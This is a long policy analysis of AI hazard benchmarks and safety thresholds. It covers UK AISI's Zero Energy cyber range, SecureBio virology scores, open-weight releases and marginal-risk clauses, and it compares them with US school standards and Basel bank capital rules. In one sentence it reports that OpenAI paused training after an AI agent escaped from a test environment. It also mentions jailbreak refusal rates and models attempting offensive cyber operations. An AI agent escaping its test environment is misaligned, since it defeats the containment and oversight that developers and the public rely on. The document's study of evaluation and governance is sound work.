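The institute had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it spent the following months building harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted path through it, so a model has to find a way in that the builders did not intend.

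On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Within one generation of OpenAI's models, the score went from no successes to success on every attempt. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. When scores jump this suddenly, there is little warning before a model masters the range, and the completion rate can't be used to rank models that have mastered it. Those models can still be ranked by time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra on both.

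The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the scores do not measure what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute has not shown that either model could break into a company that was defending itself.

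The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's Critical threshold. Zero Energy is good evidence for the part of that threshold about planning and running novel attacks, but weaker evidence for the part about building zero-day exploits.

However, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical three months before the institute published its results, so the range did not trigger the original rating. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in November. An independent test that supports a developer's judgement is still valuable, particularly when outsiders cannot easily check the developer's own evidence.

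OpenAI's threshold also seems to have had more effect on Astra than on GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company delayed Astra's release in August after safety tests. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of its existing model, to help them prepare for autonomous attacks. It also trained Astra to resist misuse better. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

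The December results do not yet allow a comparison between developers like the one in April, because the AI Security Institute tested only OpenAI's models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute says it expects to test other companies' models in future. Anthropic gives its models no cyber rating, so its judgement of its later models shows mainly in who may use them and with which filters. Google DeepMind is missing from the earlier comparison too. Anterola and colleagues tabulate results on The Last Ones for six models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

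## What does a common test suite achieve while each developer keeps its own thresholds?

While developers keep their own thresholds, a common test suite mainly helps people outside the company that built the model. They can compare models and check a developer's claims, and the scores provide data for setting a threshold later. But there is no well-documented case of a developer delaying a model or strengthening its safeguards because a rival had done so at a similar score. In the clearest cases on record, developers used scores on common tests to support releasing a model openly.

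### Comparing models and checking claims

The April comparison on The Last Ones involved only two developers, but SecureBio's dashboard of common biology tests gives scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio runs every model in the same configuration because developers may otherwise run and score the same benchmark differently, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

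Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test show how quickly models have improved at virology. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and outperformed all of them.

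This record helps people who have to prepare for dangerous abilities. A company that sells synthetic DNA, for example, could use it to decide how soon to tighten its screening of orders. A general measure of AI progress might mislead that company. In July 2026, CAISI judged the open model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but on virology questions GLM-5.2 scored about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship that month.

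Common tests also help customers and government agencies check a developer's claims about its own model. Z.ai said that the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, which suggested that CAISI's set-up was sound. But on CAISI's own private software-engineering test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The same kind of check would work with a hazard benchmark, although this test was not one.

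Keeping a test private stops developers from training on the questions, but then only the owner can repeat the test. Repeated runs also sometimes produce different scores. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave the model 21.4%, while a later comparison with Kimi K3 put it at 24%, according to TechInformed. This gap hardly affects a ranking, but it would matter if a developer's threshold lay between the two scores.

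A shared score also makes it easier to notice when a developer interprets its results leniently. SecureBio reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outperform every virologist on its test, which puts it well past OpenAI's trigger. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces SecureBio's test of biological refusals, notes that Google DeepMind still placed the model below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it took precautions. This may be because the two companies word their thresholds differently, but a regulator or auditor who sees both results knows which company to ask for an explanation.

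### Ruling out danger cheaply

A small developer can use common tests to decide whether it needs more expensive ones. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose models are well behind the best. The company fills in cut-off scores on cheap benchmarks, each well below what human experts and the leading models of early 2024 achieved. For a test on laboratory protocols, the template's reference points are 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o.

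If a model scores below every cut-off and the company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, then under the template it counts as safe to release with respect to catastrophic risks. If even one score is above a cut-off, the company runs more thorough tests, which might include a trial with people. The company saves money because others have already measured how experts and older models perform.

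Developers of the strongest open models can no longer use biology question sets in this way. Reflection AI ran 13 open models, including Beam, on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens. The lowest score was 48.3%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. On a molecular biology test, the lowest score was 43.2%, compared with 33% for experts.

### Judging a new model by older ones

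A model that scores too high for such a cut-off may still be no more capable than one already in use. The *relative capability assessment*, the method Reflection used for Beam, is meant for such models. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the developer runs the new model and an older one on the same benchmarks, with the same prompting, and checks whether leaked questions or refusals have distorted the scores. If the new model does consistently worse than one already judged safe without safeguards, the developer infers that the new model is safe too. If it does about as well as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with similar ones.

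A model that outscores every older model does not automatically need deeper testing. The Forum suggests that the developer consider how close the model might be to a dangerous level and how well benchmark scores predict real-world ability. If the model seems far from that level, a modest improvement may be acceptable.

However, this method is no more reliable than the decision to release the older model. If that decision was a mistake, or the developer accepted a risk that others would not, every model that later qualifies by comparison has the same problem. Small increases can also add up. If each developer accepts a score up to three points above the highest existing score, the highest score could rise by 15 points over five releases, although no developer accepted an increase of more than three.

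OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, show how one release becomes the standard for another. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that these versions did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and that in biology they matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open models. A year later, Reflection AI included the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, among the 12 it used as a baseline for Beam.

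o3 looks like a less reassuring reference point now than it did then. Its virology score was well above the trigger that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI weighs several tests, so this does not prove that it rated o3 wrongly. But Beam's baseline included a model that OpenAI had assessed partly by comparison with o3, and nothing in Reflection's method required it to look at that rating again.

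*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the usual argument for such comparisons, that a model adds little risk by duplicating an ability that is already cheap and available. But it warns that a comparison at release does not show how much harm the model could cause later, and it advises developers to test again after any material change in the model's training, tools or release condition. Retesting is difficult with open weights because other people can make these changes without telling the developer.

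The baseline can also change quickly. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reported that Meta released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open, the day before Reflection released Beam. Muse Spark Open was not among the 12 models in Beam's baseline.

### Gathering evidence for later standards

Whoever writes a common threshold will need data to base it on. OpenAI, for instance, based its virology trigger on virologists' scores. Several proposals from late 2026 rely on the same idea, that people should gather evidence now to write better rules later.

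Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, about the risk of people losing control of AI. Developing a standard, in Cotra's view, requires some agreement about how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that is working. Cotra considers companies' present claims too vague to verify or disprove, and therefore thinks that producing and publishing much more evidence is more urgent than auditing those claims.

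Cotra gives three reasons for making that evidence public. Rival companies learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company employees from faster development, could help write the standards. Readers could also judge whether an outside evaluator had investigated competently or been too friendly to the company.

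A common set of hazard benchmarks would meet only part of this demand. Cotra wants companies to describe their safety practices in enough detail for others to copy, and benchmark scores don't contain that detail. Cotra also doubts some existing tests, because companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them safer. Cotra sees evidence as a step towards industry-wide standards, so the argument does not support stopping at common benchmarks.

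California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, follows similar reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose evidence and gives government bodies a role in checking it. The report says the law should not be the final step. Because each company chooses its own methods, the evidence may be hard to compare, and common tests would make comparison easier.

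OpenAI has asked for shared limits as well as shared measurement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". Lehane called on governments to develop common ways to measure how far AI is speeding up AI research, and also asked for shared "safety bars" that would determine when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that national institutions agree on testing methods and recognise trusted evidence, which could spare developers from repeating the same test in each country.

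Collecting scores first has a drawback, however. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend identifying the decision a test will inform before designing it, and agreeing on the threshold at the design stage. They consider threshold disputes much more damaging once the results are in. By then, each developer knows which side of a proposed cut-off its model would fall on. A regulator could reduce this problem by using older models' scores to choose a cut-off and applying it only to models that nobody has tested yet.

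### What a table of scores leaves out

Two models with similar scores can look equally risky even when their safeguards are very different. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark, which would leave its score blank in a table of capability results.

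Testers can avoid such gaps by switching safeguards off, as CAISI did with the filters on American closed models. The scores then give a better estimate of what the models can do, but only the open models are available to the public without safeguards.

It helps to publish refusal rates next to capability scores, as SecureBio does on its dashboard. Among the 13 open models that Reflection tested, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk biology prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten each refused at most 35.9%. But a refusal rate also depends on how the tester words the request. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks but refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose.

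A common suite may also draw attention to the abilities that are easiest to score. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists two question sets, the virology test and parts of LAB-Bench, among the three public biology benchmarks that AI companies use most. Reflection ran each of its automated biology tests three times on all 13 models, while its trial with people covered only two. Its laboratory trials, which are for more capable models, are still at an early stage. Such trials are expensive, so this is understandable, but it means that most of the table contains the weakest kind of evidence about real attacks.

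The 

choice of summary figure can also change how a model ranks. On SecureBio's task on evading DNA suppliers' screening, Beam came eleventh of the 13 models by average score but fifth when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts on each DNA sequence. An attacker who can check the results and try again may care more about the best attempt.

### Has a shared score changed a release?

Several developers have released open models that score far above OpenAI's 31% trigger on the virology test. The open models in this table took the text-only version, while GPT-5.6 Sol took a version with images.

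| Model | Virology score | Release condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | OpenAI's servers, with filters and restricted access to sensitive abilities |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | Open weights |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% | Open weights |
| Beam | 52% | Open weights |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | Open weights |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | Open weights |

The order of the models means little, because each open model's score is based on 107 questions and has a sampling error of roughly nine or ten points either way, and the two versions of the test are not directly comparable. But the gap between these scores and 31% is too large for sampling error to explain.

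Some open models had caught up on this kind of knowledge by 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably.

This shows that other developers have not treated OpenAI's trigger as a reason to keep their weights private, though it does not prove that the open models are dangerous. Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", partly because most open models do not compete at the frontier, but at least five open models do on this test.

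A government assessment of Kimi K3 gives a more direct example from cyber security. In July 2026, the British and American institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. UK AISI noted that Moonshot AI had already announced that it would publish the weights at the end of the month. The company then published them as planned.

Moonshot could also have found some reassurance in the results. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, higher than GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open model in June. But TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot was free to weigh each result as it chose, or to ignore them all.

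The evidence that shared scores affect releases is clearer when the scores support open release, as they did in Reflection's case for releasing Beam. Outsiders had little chance to challenge that case before the release, because Reflection released the weights in October and published its technical report in November.

Developers may have reacted privately to a rival's score, so the lack of public examples does not prove that shared scores never lead to stronger safeguards. The closest case is GPT-5.6 Sol. Its virology score contributed to OpenAI's decision to add filters, but only because OpenAI had already attached a trigger to the test.

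## What happened in other fields that had a common test but separate cut-offs?

In American schooling and international banking, organisations that judged themselves by their own standards have long been compared with one another. US states raised their school cut-offs without a federal rule on where to set them, although most of the recorded change came more than ten years after the first published comparison. In banking, a shared exercise revealed large differences, and regulators then decided to limit them. AI lacks some of the conditions that helped in both cases.

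### "Proficient" in fifty states

Each American state decides what score counts as "proficient" on its own school tests, so a state can report more proficient pupils just by lowering that score.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a common test taken by samples of pupils in every state, makes the states' proficiency marks comparable. Since 2003, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, has published studies that place each state's mark on NAEP's scale of 0 to 500. Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, explain the method with the example of a state where 70% of pupils meet the state's own mark. The statisticians find the NAEP score that the top 70% of pupils in that state reached, 241 in this example, and use it as their estimate of where the state's mark lies. People can therefore compare two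 states' standards even if the states use different tests.

In 2013 the highest and lowest state cut-offs for proficiency in fourth-grade reading (about age ten) were 76 points apart on the NAEP scale. NAEP's own Basic and Proficient levels, at 208 and 238, are only 30 points apart. In 26 of the 48 states with full data, a pupil could count as proficient with a score below NAEP's Basic level.

| Test (number of states compared) | Gap between highest and lowest marks, in points: 2013, 2019, 2022 | States with marks below NAEP Basic: 2013, 2019, 2022 |
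|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading (48) | 76, 38, 49 | 26, 1, 2 |
| Grade 4 mathematics (49) | 49, 38, 33 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Grade 8 reading (45) | 65, 52, 49 | 9, 1, 2 |
| Grade 8 mathematics (32) | 53, 45, 52 | 5, 0, 0 |

Between 2013 and 2019, states mostly raised their standards rather than competing to have the easiest one. The lowest cut-offs rose on all four tests, and more states set cut-offs as high as NAEP's Proficient level.

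The record since 2019 is mixed. In fourth-grade reading the gap widened again, with two more states at Proficient and one more below Basic. NCES's *2024 preliminary findings* put three states below Basic and two at Proficient on that test. I would not treat this as a decline yet, because the agency used a shorter method and the final version of the previous study changed the results for 11 states. A state's estimated mark can also shift even if the state changes nothing, for instance because a different sample of pupils took NAEP.

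The eighth-grade mathematics row is the most relevant to the common floor that Anterola and colleagues propose. In 2013 five states had marks below Basic and none had a mark at Proficient. By 2022 none were below Basic and nine were at Proficient, yet the gap between the highest and lowest marks was practically the same. The states had all cleared a minimum level without agreeing on a standard. Under a common floor, AI developers would likewise have to clear a minimum but would not have to agree on a standard.

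### Did the comparisons raise the marks?

The common test clearly exposed the differences between states. It is much less clear whether this led them to raise their marks, and Yee and Cramer don't offer a cause for the increase.

The timing suggests that publication was not enough. Ten years after NCES began publishing comparisons, more than half the states still had fourth-grade reading cut-offs below Basic, and six years later only one did. If embarrassment had been the main cause, we might have expected more of the change earlier, though officials may have needed years to replace their tests.

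Some states also began to share a standard. By 2022 at least ten used tests from the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium, which has one mark for all its members. That mark fell within NAEP's Basic range on all four tests. Shared standards may have helped, but they can't explain all of the change, because the number of states with marks below Basic in fourth-grade reading fell by 25 between 2013 and 2019.

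No federal authority set the states' cut-offs. NCES warns against concluding that states should copy NAEP's levels, because what suits a national survey may not suit a particular state. But federal law requires every state to define and report its standards, and Congress made participation in NAEP compulsory, according to the technical notes NCES (2026) released with the study. States could therefore choose a low cut-off, but they had to have one and could not keep it out of the comparison.

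### Banks that ranked borrowers alike

A bank has to fund part of its business with capital, which is money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. The amount required depends on the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Many large banks calculate the weights with their own models, which estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would lose in a default.

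Banks had to meet a common minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, but each used its own model to calculate its ratio. The arrangement in AI is almost the reverse, because developers increasingly share the test but choose their own cut-offs. Either arrangement can let a company get the result it wants.

In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, measured how much banks' risk models differed. In its study, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book*, 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. They ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how risky each one was. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the most extreme models could have moved the reported ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction.

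Suppose a bank has $10 billion in capital and a typical model puts its risk-weighted assets at $100 billion, which gives a ratio of 10%. For the same loans, a lenient model that counted $83 billion would raise the ratio to 12%, and a cautious one that counted $125 billion would lower it to 8%. Most banks fell within a narrower range than this.

As with OpenAI and Reflection AI on the virology test, agreement on the ranking left the level of risk open.

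The Committee also had data from more than 100 banks on their actual loans, and found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned. Ranking banks by average risk weight would therefore have made some look lenient when they merely had safer customers. Having every bank assess the same borrowers avoided this problem.

Regulators caused some of the differences. In a companion exercise for the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), 15 banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical trading portfolio. About a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that national supervisors had applied to particular banks' results. These multipliers usually made the requirements stricter, but supervisors typically did not disclose them, so an outsider could not have known whether a bank's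 high figure reflected its own caution or its supervisor's multiplier.

### What exposure changed, and what regulators changed

The European Union made such comparisons annual. If a bank's estimates differ greatly from those of its peers, its supervisor must find out why, and must act if the bank is underestimating its capital needs without good reason.

The European Banking Authority's report on the latest exercise, EBA (2026), shows some convergence. For corporate borrowers, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of banks' default estimates fell from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The spread among the middle half of banks hardly changed, so most of the narrowing came from outliers. Estimates of how much a bank loses after a default showed no clear trend.

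Exposure probably explains only part of the narrowing. EBA suggests that the narrower range may reflect the work of regulators and supervisors, who also wrote detailed rules on estimating defaults during those years. When EBA asked supervisors how they had used the latest results, 49% of the answers were "not used to identify new underestimates". EBA explains that in many cases supervisors were already addressing the problem by other means.

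The remaining errors also tend to favour the banks, because a low estimate reduces the capital a bank needs. Supervisors judged about 10–13% of estimates in several portfolios to be unjustifiably low, but rarely judged more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. This bias remains after more than a decade of comparison, even though supervisors can demand corrections.

The Basel Committee's oversight body took a more direct approach in December 2017 and agreed on an *output floor*. Under the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), a bank must count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what a standard formula gives, even if its own models give less. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to count $72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 10%, it would need $7.25 billion in capital instead of $6 billion.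 Deutsche Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* describes this as a 27.5% cap on the saving a bank can get from its own models.

Exposing the variation seems to have mattered here by persuading regulators to act. Deutsche Bundesbank (2018) cites the Committee's findings of wide variation in its account of the reforms. But the agreement came more than four years after the 2013 study, and the oversight body then allowed another four years before a five-year phase-in was due to begin.

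The output floor applies to a bank's total, so banks can still disagree about how risky a borrower is, and a bank can be lenient about one group of loans if it is stricter about others. Banks can also hold more capital than the floor requires, and countries can impose tougher rules. In this respect it resembles the common floor proposed for AI.

That limit is now under strain. In March 2026, American regulators proposed a single set of capital requirements for the largest banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the proposal would remove the "advanced approaches", under which those banks use internal models for credit risk. This would be stricter than an output floor, because banks could no longer use those models to reduce their required capital at all. For trading risk, however, Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies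 Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports that the proposal rejects the output floor, and warns that other countries may relax their own rules in response.

*Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the American decision had left the EU with difficult choices. By November, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), the options included making temporary relief from the floor permanent, which would reduce requirements more than any other option by 2033. Even after regulators agree on a common limit, they can gradually lose it if one large country departs from it.

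### Where AI differs

Both fields had measures that stayed useful for years. NAEP's cut-off scores have not changed since the early 1990s, so a mark of 208 meant the same thing in 2013 and 2022. AI tests stay useful for much less time. OpenAI, for example, suddenly mastered the hardest cyber range. Developers who needed ten years of comparisons before changing their thresholds would have to compare results across a long series of different tests.

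The UN's common system for labelling chemicals sorts them into five categories of acute toxicity, largely by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Under the text published by UNECE (2009), regulators should accept existing test data from older national systems. They could therefore change the cut-offs without repeating the tests, because a chemical's toxicity to the test animals does not change. As elicitation improves, however, an AI model's old score may understate what the model can do.

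The second difference is that banks can check their estimates against what happened. The EBA compares banks' predictions with ten years of defaults, and finds that predictions vary widely even among banks whose borrowers defaulted at similar rates. In the 2013 study, banks differed most over loans to governments, and the Basel Committee thought the scarcity of defaults might be one reason for the differences it found. The catastrophes that AI thresholds describe are even rarer, so no record of past attacks can show whether OpenAI's 31% trigger on the virology test is too high or too low.

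Bank regulators gave banks less discretion where data were scarce. The 2017 reforms restricted the use of the most advanced models for loans that seldom default, because there are few defaults to learn from. This counts against letting AI developers keep their own thresholds until the science improves, since uncertainty also makes a lenient judgement harder to challenge. But bank regulators could require a standard formula backed by decades of lending experience. Anyone setting a common threshold for AI would have much less evidence to use.

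AI also has no authority comparable to the Basel Committee's oversight body, or even to Congress in the school case. The Seoul commitments and California's SB 53 both let developers set their own thresholds, and developers do not all use the same tests.

A more basic obstacle to repeating what happened in the schools is that most AI developers have only a sentence describing the danger, with no score attached. Every state had a pass mark, so NCES could compare them and publish where each one lay. A table of AI models' results is closer to a table of pupils' grades than to NCES's comparison of pass marks. For public comparison to put similar pressure on developers, each would first have to publish the score at which it would act.

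## Why might agreement on the trigger matter more than comparable scores?

Test scores reduce risk only if developers act on them. If several developers get the same dangerous result and one does nothing, attackers can use that developer's model. This is the main reason to think agreeing on the trigger matters more than making scores comparable. But the argument holds only if developers' triggers differ more than their tests do. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on a score that each company measures on different data, which shows how hard it is to agree on a limit before agreeing on a measurement.

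### How one developer's leniency affects everyone

Suppose two companies offer models that are equally good at helping with cyberattacks, and 100 attackers a year each use one of the models for a single attack. Suppose also that an attack succeeds 2% of the time with an unfiltered model and 1% of the time with a filtered one. If neither company filters its model, an average of two attacks succeed each year. If both do, the average falls to one. If only one company filters and every attacker moves to the other's model, the average is still two. The models' capability scores are the same in all three cases.

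In practice, some attackers would not switch. If 30 of them stayed with the filtered model, the average would be 1.7 successful attacks (30 × 1% + 70 × 2%), so the careful company would achieve 30% of the reduction the two could achieve together. A lenient developer also does less damage if its model is weak or expensive. It does the most damage when its model is about as capable as the best and anyone can download it, which is roughly the situation on the virology test.

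Developers have acknowledged that their safeguards depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as calling safety "a collective action problem" and writing that catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". Google DeepMind writes that its framework would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

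A developer that acts alone also puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself.

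These two decisions also count against the argument, since neither company waited for its rivals to agree. But the delays lasted only weeks, and a company would find it much harder to keep a finished model off the market for a year while a rival sold a similar one.

A common trigger would reduce the disadvantage of holding back a model because rivals would have to act at the same score. From comparable scores alone, a company can learn that its rival has an equally dangerous model, but not whether the rival will hold it back.

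### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers' policies take rivals' behaviour into account. Under a *marginal-risk* clause, a developer judges a model by how much danger it adds to what already exists. The developer may therefore relax its safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model without them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other company. Anthropic's policy also allows this kind of argument, but requires extra approval when the company relies on it heavily.

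The usual defence of these clauses is that withholding an ability does little good once anyone can download a model that has it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. But it warns that marginal comparisons can let risk rise gradually, which it calls "risk creep". The Forum leaves the choice open and says common practices might help.

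Comparable scores could make risk creep easier if developers have no common trigger. A company that wants to use a marginal-risk clause has to show that a rival's model is about as dangerous as its own, and results on a shared hazard benchmark are convenient evidence. Reflection AI made a similar case for Beam. Other developers can justify following the most lenient developer by citing the same scores a regulator would use to identify it.

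A common trigger would give developers fewer occasions to use these clauses, because fewer dangerous models would reach the public without safeguards. But the clauses could still weaken the response to a trigger. The Forum distinguishes the point at which a model could enable extreme harm from the later decision about whether its safeguards make it acceptable to release, and says the choice of baseline matters particularly for that decision. Two companies could therefore agree that a model is dangerous, and one could still release it with weaker safeguards because a rival had done so.

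Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause allows this kind of dependence, but limits it by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival.

### When a common trigger changes little

A common trigger works only if developers measure ability in about the same way. To see why, suppose a model's true ability is a number from 0 to 100, and a developer's test has a bias equal to the measured score minus the true ability. A test with weak elicitation has a negative bias because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

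The developer acts when the measured score reaches its trigger:

true ability + bias ≥ trigger

Subtracting the bias from both sides gives the true ability at which the developer acts, or its *effective threshold*:

effective threshold = trigger − bias

| Case | Developer A | Developer B | Effective thresholds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different triggers, unbiased tests | Trigger 50, bias 0 | Trigger 70, bias 0 | 50 and 70 | 20 |
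| Common trigger, weak elicitation by B | Trigger 50, bias 0 | Trigger 50, bias −20 | 50 and 70 | 20 |
| Different triggers, B's test overstates ability | Trigger 50, bias 0 | Trigger 70, bias +20 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| Common trigger, B's test overstates ability | Trigger 50, bias 0 | Trigger 50, bias +20 | 50 and 30 | 20 |

In the first two cases, a model with a true ability of 60 would get extra safeguards from developer A but not from developer B. The public faces the same danger whether B chose a high trigger or tested its model badly. Agreeing on the trigger removes the gap in safeguards only in the first case.

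The last two cases show that a common trigger can even create a gap. B might have chosen a trigger of 70 because it knew that its test overstated ability, perhaps because some questions had leaked into the training data. If B then lowered its trigger to 50 to match A's without correcting the test, it would act much too early by A's standard.

When differences in triggers and differences in test bias push in the same direction, agreeing on the trigger helps more than agreeing on the test only if the triggers differ by more than the biases. Results from biology suggest both differences can be large. GPT-5.4's score on OpenAI's test of laboratory know-how changed by 18.8 percentage points depending on how the company counted refusals. On the virology test, Reflection AI released Beam with a score 21 points above OpenAI's trigger. These figures come from different tests, so their similarity does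 not mean the two problems are equally serious.

The 21-point gap also understates the disagreement over triggers, because Reflection AI has no trigger on that test, just as Anthropic has none for cyber abilities. A developer without a trigger has no effective threshold under the model above, and making the test more accurate would not create one.

An outside tester such as SecureBio or UK AISI can reduce differences in bias by running every model in the same way, though a standard set-up may still suit some models better than others. The tester can't give a developer a trigger, which seems the best reason to put the trigger first when developers already share a hazard benchmark. However, an effective threshold only predicts when a developer has committed to act, and a developer may act without one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

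However, if a common trigger is too high, every developer that relies on it will miss the danger at the same time. With separate triggers, one company may act early and alert the others, as OpenAI did when it publicly said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. A common minimum keeps some of this benefit because developers may still set stricter triggers, but competition discourages them from doing so.

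### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should use this measure to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards, but companies cannot yet compare their perplexity results.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then use other methods, including reinforcement learning, to make it better at solving problems and acting as an assistant. A perplexity test runs the base model on text it did not see in training.

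For each token in the test, the tester finds the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

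OpenAI published these scores for its own models for the first time. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

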